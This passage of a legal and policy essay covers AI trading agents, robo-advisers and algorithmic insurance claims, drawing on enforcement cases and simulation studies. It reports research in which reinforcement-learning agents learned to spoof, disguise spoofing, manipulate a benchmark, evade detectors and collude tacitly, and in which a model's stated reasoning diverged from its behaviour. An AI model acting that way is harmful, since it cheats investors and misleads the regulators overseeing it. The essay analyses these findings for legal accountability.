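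A firm whose agent has learned to spoof could therefore face a civil fine in London or Paris even if nobody at the firm wanted it to. Prosecutors still have to prove a guilty state of mind for the criminal offences. In the US, the CFTC said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough for spoofing, but its separate rule against fraud-based manipulation does cover reckless conduct. That rule could apply to a firm that knew its agent might spoof and released it without testing.

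### When nobody wrote the strategy

Coscia had to ask for decoy orders, but software can now learn to place them without being asked. Many trading agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward such as profit, and repeats the actions that earned it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated market where researchers gave such an agent only the goal of maximising profit. The agent learned to spoof as long as it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to make its orders look like ordinary market making.

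Trading agents can also manipulate markets without spoofing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that a profit-maximising agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. In a more encouraging result from the same review, researchers found that spoofing worked less well when they adapted it to evade detectors that they kept improving. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) traces one source of manipulation to price reactions that are not proportional to the size of the trade, which may let an agent profit from moving the price itself.

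Suppose a US firm had deployed the spoofing agent from the simulation. Its trading records might look just like Coscia's, with the same gap between large and small orders, but there would be no programmer like Park to testify that anyone wanted a decoy. The records would be evidence of what the agent did, but not of what any person intended when it placed the orders. The prosecution's best hope would be evidence that a manager saw the pattern and left the agent running. The majority in *Quoine* was willing to count this kind of later knowledge in a contract dispute.

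### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Spoofing at least leaves a pattern in one firm's orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a harm that arises between firms. In their simulated market, two algorithms trade using information about an asset's true value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders, which include random ones from uninformed "noise" traders. Each algorithm earns more if both hold back, because competing hard quickly pushes the price towards the true value and leaves them little profit.

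The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table estimating how much each possible order will earn in each situation, discounting later profits by 5% per period. After each trade it updates one entry, giving the new result a weight of 1% and the old estimate 99%. It picks orders at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms cannot communicate and have no information that a rival exists.

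The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and stopped a session only when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. They scored the profits on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise and many investors who ignore news about the asset, the average score was about 0.75. Profits were about 10% higher than under competition, and nearly all of them came from the investors who ignored the news.

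Dou and colleagues found two causes, which they call "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". To tell them apart, they forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period.

1. Where noise was low, the forced trade paid off at first, at the rival's expense. In the next period both algorithms traded aggressively and both lost money. They had learned to punish a price that moved too far. When the researchers hid the previous price from them, the collusion score fell to zero.
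2. Where noise was high, the rival did not react at all. The algorithms held back because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order that met bad luck got such a poor estimate that the algorithm never tried it again, whereas it kept repeating a lucky one until the estimate was accurate. Over time it gave up on aggressive orders that would have paid.

Both causes made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. Either is hard to challenge under US competition law, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement.

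Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how anyone can collude without an agreement or do wrong without intent. His objection is nearly right as a statement of current law, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that such conduct falls outside existing enforcement. But it does not answer their economic finding, because an investor who gets a worse price loses the same money whether the traders on the other side conspired or merely learned badly.

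A better reason for caution is that the algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods for their behavior to stabilize. Firms can run that many periods in simulation, but they would not normally train against a competitor's actual algorithm.

### Do language models collude?

Language models need no such training, since a firm can tell one to make money. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether language models punish rivals that compete. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. They prompted the agents to maximize profit and never mentioned competition or punishment.

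None of the language-model traders punished their rivals. They earned no more than they would have under competition, so they had no collusive profits to protect. The test could detect punishment, because it detected it in models that the researchers had told to punish. Some models still looked collusive by the usual measures in deep markets, because they placed much the same orders whatever the market's depth. In thin markets, the same behavior looked like fierce competition. One small model, trained against copies of itself, earned cartel-sized profits by setting its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt.

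The results also qualify those of Dou and colleagues. In Tran and Yu's simpler market, Q-learning traders held back but did not punish deviations at ordinary noise levels. At low noise they responded weakly to deviations, and deviating was still profitable.

In a separate test, agents set shop prices instead of trading. GPT-5.2 did match a rival's price cut in this test, although it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu warn against concluding that deployed trading systems are safe, because their study covered only a few models in stylised markets.

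In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models bought and sold goods in a simulated auction, and the sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure to make more profit increased it. When agents collude through messages, a regulator would at least have those messages as evidence.

For a prosecutor, a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for testimony like Park's. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and other models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 ever retaliated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a study in which the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. According to the survey, most of this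 evidence comes from simulations, and few researchers have observed agents trading with one another in a live market.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Regulators can avoid having to prove intent by asking whether the firm controlled its software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset capital or credit limits, and to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements. Brokers must describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them. Brokers also have broader supervision duties, such as those under FINRA's Rule 3110.

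The SEC first enforced its market access rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

- **2003 to 2005:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. It later moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
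- **From 27 July 2012:** Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
- **1 August, 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began emailing staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.
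- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which sent order after order because it no longer counted what it had bought or sold. Senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control connected that limit to the orders.
- **The next 45 minutes:** Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.
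- **About 10:15 a.m.:** The orders stopped. From 212 customer orders, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It now held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight did not intend these trades, but the SEC did not have to prove intent. It found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it, no automatic stop linked to the firm's capital, and no written procedure for checking new code or disconnecting a faulty system. The SEC said a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event. The chief executive's certificate also broke the rule, because a drafting error reduced it to a statement that Knight had "processes" for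 compliance.

The order calls the violations wilful, but in US securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the error had already cost.

### A typing error at Citigroup

The EU's equivalent is Article 17 of its markets directive, MiFID II. It applies when a computer decides the details of an order with little or no human intervention, so it would cover most trading agents. The firm needs effective controls to prevent erroneous orders and keep its systems from contributing to a disorderly market. It must also ensure that nobody can use those systems for a purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. More detailed EU rules require testing before release, a *kill function* that cancels all open orders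 at once, and real-time alerts within five seconds. The UK has similar duties in the rulebooks of the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks.

Both regulators used them against Citigroup's London broker in a case that began with a trader's mistake. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion.

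The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that at 08:56 a window showed the trader 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Limits that nobody could override stopped $248 billion of the order. The remaining $196 billion went to the trading system, which blocked a little more and began selling the rest in slices. The system suspended many of the orders, but shares worth $1.4 billion had been sold across Europe by the time the trader cancelled the order at 09:10. One broad European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A monitoring team emailed colleagues about the incident at 09:31, after the cancellation.

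The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 for the weak controls that let the mistake through. Citigroup's New York desk had had a fixed limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. London limited the size of each order within a basket, but the limit was $2 billion, too high to be useful. The PRA fined the firm a further £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024), in its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

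This analysis would be much the same if an agent had typed the number. The firm would still have needed a limit on the basket, and an agent can override 711 warnings faster than any trader can.

### Closing the gap or pricing it

Control duties let regulators punish accidents without proving intent. Knight and Citigroup could not escape penalties by showing that nobody meant any harm, and the regulators could prove their cases largely from the firms' own systems and order logs. The fines may matter less than they seem to, because a firm that can lose $460 million in 45 minutes already has a strong reason to test its software.

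An agent that learns to spoof is a harder case because spoofing makes money. Controls can still catch it, since Coscia's ratio of orders to trades was so unusual that a surveillance system should detect a similar one. UK and EU firms have a duty to look for such signs. The FCA fined the same Citigroup company £12,553,800 (*Final Notice*, 2022) for breaches that included Article 16(2) of the Market Abuse Regulation, which requires firms to detect and report suspicious orders.

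The US rule requires controls to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements, but a ban on spoofing that depends on intent may not cover an agent's orders if no person intended to cancel them. The firm could then argue that there was no breach for its controls to prevent. European regulators avoid this problem because they define manipulation by its effect, so their control duties apply even if nobody intended to manipulate the market.

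Learned collusion escapes both the rules that require intent and the rules that punish failures of control. Controls check for orders that are too large, too frequent or too far from the market price, but a colluding algorithm trades less than it otherwise would, so each firm's records look like those of a cautious trader. Unlike Knight, which lost money from its mistake, a colluding firm profits. Its only penalty would be a fine, which it would not have to pay if its controls were reasonable.

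Regulators could instead test algorithms before release, using forced deviations like those of Tran and Yu. They would need copies of several competitors' agents and a realistic market, which no single firm can supply. They would also need to know why the agents don't compete fully. Hiding the last price stopped Dou and colleagues' algorithms from punishing each other, but would do little about algorithms that never learned to compete.

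## Fiduciary duty when software gives advice or manages money

US federal law makes an investment adviser a fiduciary to its clients, with duties of care and loyalty that still apply when software chooses the investments. Brokers have a narrower duty. The UK's main rule for retail customers requires firms to aim for good outcomes without making them fiduciaries.

### Care and loyalty

The Supreme Court found advisers' fiduciary duty in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940's ban on fraud, although the Act does not define the duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Suppose a retired teacher gives an adviser $300,000 to manage for a yearly fee, and the adviser's software agent decides what to buy and sell.

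Under the duty of care, the adviser must ask the teacher about her finances, experience and goals, and generally keep this information up to date. It must investigate what it recommends and reasonably believe that its advice is in her best interest. It must seek the best overall terms for her trades and, because she pays a continuing fee, monitor her portfolio quite closely. It may recommend an expensive fund if other advantages outweigh the cost, and it cannot choose a fund only because it is the cheapest.

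Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser must not place its own interests ahead of the client's. It must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If a conflict already exists, the adviser cannot merely say that it "may" have one. The client can consent by remaining a client, unless the adviser should have realised that she did not understand the conflict. Even with her consent, the advice must be in her best interest.

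The duty covers conflicts that might sway an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", so it could cover a bias that nobody chose. For example, an agent that learns from the firm's revenue could come to favour funds that pay the firm more, even if no employee told it to. The SEC requires an adviser to eliminate or reduce any conflict that it cannot explain well enough for a client to consent. A firm that doesn't know why its agent keeps buying in-house funds can hardly explain the conflict to a client, so it would have to change the agent.

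### What a client can sign away

The teacher and the adviser can agree on the scope of the service. If she buys a single financial plan, the adviser would probably have no duty to monitor her investments afterward. She might instead agree to quarterly monitoring.

No client, whether a retail investor or a large, sophisticated pension fund, can agree that an advisory firm is not its fiduciary, accept all the firm's conflicts of interest in one blanket clause, or release the firm from a specific obligation under the Investment Advisers Act. A term under which the client accepts whatever the AI decides would therefore not release the firm from its duty. The SEC also sees few if any circumstances in which a firm could lawfully ask a retail client to sign a clause excusing the firm from liability that the client cannot legally waive, because the clause could mislead the client into thinking they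 have no claim.

### Why the duty stays with the firm

In agency law, the client is the principal, the advisory firm is the client's agent, and the software is only the firm's instrument. The SEC applies the whole Investment Advisers Act to "robo-advisers", which manage portfolios by software. Article 54 of a 2017 EU regulation under MiFID II is even more direct. An investment firm must assess whether its advice suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility.

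The duty to have a reasonable belief about a recommendation is hard to apply to a decision nobody reviewed. A human adviser can form a belief about each recommendation, but when an agent buys a fund overnight, nobody at the firm has any belief about that purchase. The firm can only have a belief about the system, such as a belief based on tests that it chooses suitable funds for cautious retired people. An inquiry into one bad purchase would therefore quickly turn to the system's design and testing.

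The SEC only has to prove negligence under section 206(2) of the Act, while section 206(1) requires an intent to deceive or something close to it. The teacher has more limited rights under the Act. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v Lewis* (1979) that a client can ask a court to undo an unlawful advisory contract and return her fees, but cannot claim damages for her investment losses. To recover those losses, she needs a claim under state law, which her contract may require her to arbitrate.

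### The broker's rule and the Consumer Duty

Under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, a US broker that recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. The duty applies to the recommendation, so the broker generally does not have to monitor the account afterwards. But a broker whose software agent trades an account with unlimited discretion will usually count as an adviser and owe the full fiduciary duty.

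Part of the broker's rule also rarely applies to automated recommendations. Brokers must reduce conflicts that give an individual employee an incentive to put himself or the firm ahead of the customer, such as a bonus for selling one fund. Because software earns no bonus, this requirement does not apply if the firm has built its own preference for that fund into the agent. The firm must still disclose or eliminate the conflict, and the recommendation must still be in the customer's best interest.

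The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty doesn't make the firm a fiduciary. The firm can still bargain for its own profit as long as the customer gets fair value. Nor does the duty require it to guarantee that every investment will do well. A firm that manages a client's portfolio may separately be a fiduciary under English common law, because it has undertaken to act for the client.

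A customer cannot sue for breach of the Consumer Duty, but she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service or sue under older rules, including the requirement that advice be suitable. The Duty's advantage is that the FCA can look at results across many customers, even if the firm disclosed everything. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the Mills Review raises doubts about whether a customer's one-off consent is enough when an AI makes thousands of small decisions over time. The American duty of loyalty has the same problem because it relies heavily on informed consent.

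### The error that AXA Rosenberg hid

Barr Rosenberg helped pioneer investing by computer model. His firm's model made decisions largely without human involvement. One component valued companies, another measured risk, and an "optimizer" balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes what went wrong.

In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk component to the optimizer. Some of the risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the code failed to convert them to the same scale. It could therefore treat 0.05, meaning 5%, as 0.05%. The optimizer gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to a single industry.

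An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Rosenberg told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the next version of the model. Clients were already complaining about poor returns, which the firm blamed on market volatility. In October, when a director asked about the model's performance, Rosenberg said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the error in November. The firm told its clients in April 2010, about two weeks after SEC examiners had arrived.

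The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firms repaid all of it and, according to NYU Law, also paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry. The SEC (2012) called these the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

Rosenberg breached his duty by concealing the error. The SEC took no action against the programmers for making it. The settlement covered all the losses, including those from the two years before anyone at the firm noticed the mistake. If the firm had told its clients promptly, the SEC would have had to argue that inadequate testing was itself a breach, and it might not have brought a case.

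### The models that Two Sigma left open

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, knew from its staff by March 2019 that its models were vulnerable to tampering, but it did not deal with the weaknesses until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

The SEC (2025) charged a pair of Two Sigma companies with breaching their fiduciary duties by failing to address known vulnerabilities, and with related compliance and supervision failures. The firm repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in penalties, split equally between the two companies. The settlement also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

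In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, the employee who had allegedly changed the models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he deceived Two Sigma to get millions of dollars in pay.

The firm was a victim of the alleged fraud, but it also breached its duty to clients because people there knew about the weakness and did not fix it. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, or that an outsider can manipulate, would create a similar risk. A firm that had been warned of this risk and did nothing could hardly defend itself by blaming the attacker.

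### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. The portfolios held part of each client's money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told its robo-adviser clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce their returns without reducing their risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the real basis was "how much money the company wanted to make". The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, made up of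 a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest.

The software worked as Schwab intended. People at the company had made a commercial decision about the cash and then described it to clients as a neutral calculation. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that a federal judge in California had dismissed clients' own class action over the same product six days earlier.

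Better disclosure would have answered the charge that Schwab misled its clients, but it would not by itself have made the portfolios suitable. The adviser would still have needed a reasonable belief that holding so much cash was in each client's best interest. The SEC did not have to resolve that harder question because the misleading statements were enough to support its case.

### Tax services that did less than promised

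Many robo-advisers offer *tax-loss harvesting*, in which software sells investments that have fallen in value so that the client can use the loss to offset taxable gains. US tax law disallows the loss in a *wash sale*, where the client buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale.

Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it did not. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used its service over more than three years. In December 2018 the company settled these and other charges for $250,000. On the same day, the SEC (2018) brought a separate case against Hedgeable, which had advertised performance figures based on less than 4% of its clients' accounts. The agency described the two cases as its first against robo-advisers.

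Betterment's failures were closer to ordinary software problems. The company changed how often its program scanned accounts for losses, had a programming constraint that affected some clients, and made two coding errors that stopped the program from harvesting losses for others. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or at most $160 each on average. The SEC (2023) found that Betterment had misstated or omitted these facts and lacked adequate written procedures to prevent such breaches. It also found that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty by changing contracts without notifying clients in advance. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which was to go to the affected clients.

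In both cases the companies misdescribed what their software did. Betterment's case is a more useful precedent for agents because it rested on section 206(2), which a company can violate through negligence alone. A company that updates its agent every few weeks can easily forget to update the description it gives clients.

### No case about a single bad decision

In these cases, the SEC punished AXA Rosenberg, Schwab, Wealthfront and Betterment for false or missing disclosure, and Two Sigma for poor control of its models. It did not punish any of them for a single bad investment that software made for one client. Schwab's case involved a design choice, but the SEC charged the company with failing to disclose it.

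One practical reason is that the SEC has limited staff, and an error across 25,000 accounts justifies an investigation better than one poor purchase. Such an error is also easier to prove, because investigators can compare what the firm promised with what its code did. To show that a purchase was not in a client's best interest, they would have to work out what a reasonable adviser would have done at the time, because a loss alone proves little.

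The duty of care still covers individual advice. If an agent put the retired teacher's entire savings into a fund designed for day traders, the SEC could allege negligence even if the firm had disclosed that it used AI. The firm might answer that it had tested the agent thoroughly and that such failures were rare. These cases offer little guidance on that defence, because all the firms settled and none of the settlements depended on it.

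A London lawsuit could have produced a ruling on related questions, but the parties settled before trial. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, had hired the investment manager Tyndaris to trade through an AI system called K1, which used news and social media to predict US stock futures. K1 lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris later sued Li's company, VWM, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, mainly alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do when selling it, which Tyndaris denied.

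### A stricter rule that the SEC abandoned

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that used "predictive data analytics" in dealing with investors. A firm would have had to test the technology before using it, look for conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effect. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, so Schwab could not have solved its problem by disclosing it more clearly.

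The proposal also covered app design, such as prompts that encourage customers to trade more often. This would have helped with agents, which can influence a customer without making a formal recommendation. But critics said the proposal's definition of the technology was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also objected that the SEC was abandoning a system in which informed clients can accept a conflict of interest. The first criticism was fair, but a narrower definition could have addressed it. The second is less convincing for conflicts that a client cannot understand, which the SEC already expected advisers to eliminate or reduce.

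In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this proposal along with thirteen others and said it would have to issue a new one to return to the subject. The existing duties remained. For the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC told its examiners to check whether firms describe their AI accurately, supervise it adequately, and have controls to keep automated advice consistent with their duties to investors. These checks closely match the earlier enforcement cases.

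### Loyalty from the makers of personal agents

The retired teacher might use an app instead of an adviser to manage her money. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) describes "financial agents" that could help households run their daily finances and build long-term security, and sees a need for safeguards that keep such agents serving their users' interests. The Advisers Act covers advice about securities, so the maker of an app that chooses her savings account or mortgage may owe her no fiduciary duty. If the app chooses shares, the duty depends on whether its maker counts as an adviser.

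One argument for a duty of loyalty is that a customer would depend on a financial app much as she would on a human adviser. She gives it access to her money because she lacks the time or knowledge to make the decisions herself, and she cannot easily tell whether it chose a savings account for its interest rate or for a referral fee. Freshfields reports that the Mills Review warned that AI providers could earn money from referrals, commissions and partnerships while remaining outside financial regulation. Regulated firms complain that they cannot offer personalised help that unregulated AI platforms already give. One in five UK adults is open to letting AI make decisions for them, so the market for such agents could be large.

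A duty that users cannot waive would also stop software makers from disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service. Without such a duty, users would have to find and understand each conflict of interest themselves.

The argument against holding developers to a fiduciary duty is that an adviser's duty depends on the services it agrees to provide, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that someone is using it to choose a pension. If the developer owed loyalty to every user who asked about money, it might block financial questions altogether. This would most hurt people who cannot afford an adviser, who are among those Quick and colleagues think agents could help.

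In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Jack Balkin's proposal that online companies should owe duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and an advertising-funded company profits from behaviour that may harm its users. A legal duty of loyalty could make such a company look trustworthy without changing how it earns money. Their objection applies to a finance agent that depends on commissions, but it has much less force against one funded by user subscriptions.

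Legislators could instead ban undisclosed referral payments or extend something like the Consumer Duty to these products. The ban would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover an agent that favours its maker's own savings account. The duty would cover poor outcomes but still let the maker pursue its own interests within the limits of fair value.

A narrower duty of loyalty would avoid much of the difficulty. It could apply only to a company that offers an agent specifically for managing money and lets it choose or carry out transactions. That company knows what the user is relying on it to do and can decide how it gets paid. A developer would not owe the duty merely because the agent runs on its model. The company would still need a way to show that payments from providers did not influence the agent, for example by changing the payments in a test and checking whether the agent's recommendations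 changed.

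## Insurance claims decided or steered by an algorithm

An insurer is not normally a fiduciary of its policyholders, and it may contest a claim to protect its own money. But it must honor the policy and handle claims fairly. American patients are testing these duties in lawsuits against the health insurers UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over two computer programs. One program forecasts how long a patient will need care, and the other checks whether a treatment matches a diagnosis. Neither is an autonomous agent. The insurers say that doctors made the decisions, so the courts may have to decide how much a doctor must do before a decision counts as the doctor's own.

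### One patient's claim

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, was hospitalized with a fractured leg and ankle. He moved to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, and had physical therapy in early July. UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, under which private companies provide the US government's health cover for older people. UnitedHealth then stopped paying for his care, and appeals on his behalf did not restore the cover. His estate and other patients or their families sued. They allege that such refusals cost them up to $70,000 out of pocket, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal court* (2025).

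*Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth* concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed. According to the complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care he will need after leaving hospital. The company told Becker's that the program considers a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to perform daily activities, and that it is not generative AI (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

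A forecast does little harm if staff are free to depart from it, but the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff risked losing their jobs if they did. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* (Hilton, 2026) cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, that is less than five hours. A target this tight makes sense only as an average over many patients, and even then an employee who allows one patient three extra days has to keep other patients' stays below their forecasts to compensate.

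UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is only "a guide" that helps staff suggest care and families plan, and that only medical directors make coverage decisions. In 2024 it told the court that it did not use nH Predict at all, but by 2026 it was arguing that it had not used the program before July 2019. The two statements are consistent only if the first referred to use in coverage decisions.

### The promise about who decides

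In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims go ahead, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*. American courts read this covenant into contracts to stop one side from depriving the other of the benefit of the deal. Both claims rested on a statement in UnitedHealth's plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on customers' care. According to the plaintiffs, the documents never mentioned artificial intelligence.

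This sentence mattered because the court could compare it with what UnitedHealth did, and would not have to decide whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether a forecast is a sensible way to ration therapy. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan's terms.

A case that depends on one sentence is fragile because the insurer can change that sentence. If the insurer tells customers in next year's documents that software may decide, next year's patients will have no such claim. Basing the case on a promise also makes the loss hard to quantify. If a doctor who read the whole file would have stopped the cover on the same day, the patient lost a review but perhaps no money.

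The plaintiffs' answer to the second problem is that consumers paid a "price premium" for their plans, a term used in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). On this theory, customers paid for a plan in which clinicians decide and got a less valuable one, whatever happened to their individual claims. UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the *filed rate doctrine*, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The magistrate judge allowed the defence in September 2026, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The ruling leaves open whether the defence will succeed.

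### Good faith and unfair claims practices

Policyholders outside Medicare have stronger claims. In many states they can sue an insurer in tort for *bad faith* and recover more than the policy promised, including damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages.

States differ on what a claimant must prove. In California the main question is whether the insurer withheld benefits unreasonably. The state's Supreme Court held in *Egan v Mutual of Omaha* (1979) that an insurer cannot reasonably refuse a claim without thoroughly investigating it. In Wisconsin, under *Anderson v Continental Insurance* (1978), the claimant must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for the refusal and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it.

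The Wisconsin test requires knowledge, so it looks difficult to apply to software, which has none. But *Anderson* lets a court infer that knowledge if the insurer was recklessly indifferent to the facts or to the proofs the policyholder submitted. An insurer that refuses a claim without opening the file comes close to such indifference. The insurer could answer that it had good reason to trust its software, and the dispute would then be about how well it had tested the program.

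State statutes on unfair claims practices also apply. Most follow a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state insurance regulators coordinate. The model law forbids insurers to refuse claims without a reasonable investigation. An insurer that does so violates the law only if it acts flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the rules, or does it often enough to show a general business practice. An insurer whose program applies the same flawed check to every claim could easily meet the second condition. In many states only the regulator can enforce these statutes, which weakens them. California's Supreme Court ruled out private lawsuits under that state's version in *Moradi-Shalal v Fireman's Fund* (1988).

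Tunheim dismissed five claims that Lokken's estate had brought against UnitedHealth, holding that federal law displaced them. They were a bad-faith claim, claims based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes, and a claim for *unjust enrichment*, which would have made UnitedHealth give back money it had unfairly kept.

### Strict federal rules with a weak remedy

The Medicare Act displaces state law on any subject that federal Medicare standards already regulate. Those standards include section 422.101 of the federal health regulations, which requires insurers to consider the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding medical necessity. Section 422.566 requires a physician or other suitable health professional to review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

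The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied these rules to software in guidance issued in February 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but it cannot end care on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. If the plaintiffs are right about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict, the company did what CMS says an insurer must not do.

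The federal rules that best fit Lokken's complaint also barred most of his estate's claims. To decide whether UnitedHealth acted in bad faith, the court would have had to judge whether it was reasonable to refuse cover and to use nH Predict to do so, and federal standards already govern both questions. CMS can penalise an insurer that breaks those standards, but a patient's own remedy is to appeal for the cover he lost.

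That appeal has four levels. An independent review organisation considers the case, then reconsiders it if asked. The case can then go to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. A patient must normally complete all four levels before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had done so.

Tunheim excused them. Patients who lost cover had to pay for care or go without it while they appealed, and some allegedly got worse or died. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that no case qualified for court. A judge has to assume at this stage of a lawsuit that such allegations are true. UnitedHealth denies them.

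### What the 90% figure measures

The most famous number in the case is the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) points out that the claim spread again on social media as breaking news in September 2026, almost three years after the lawsuit began.

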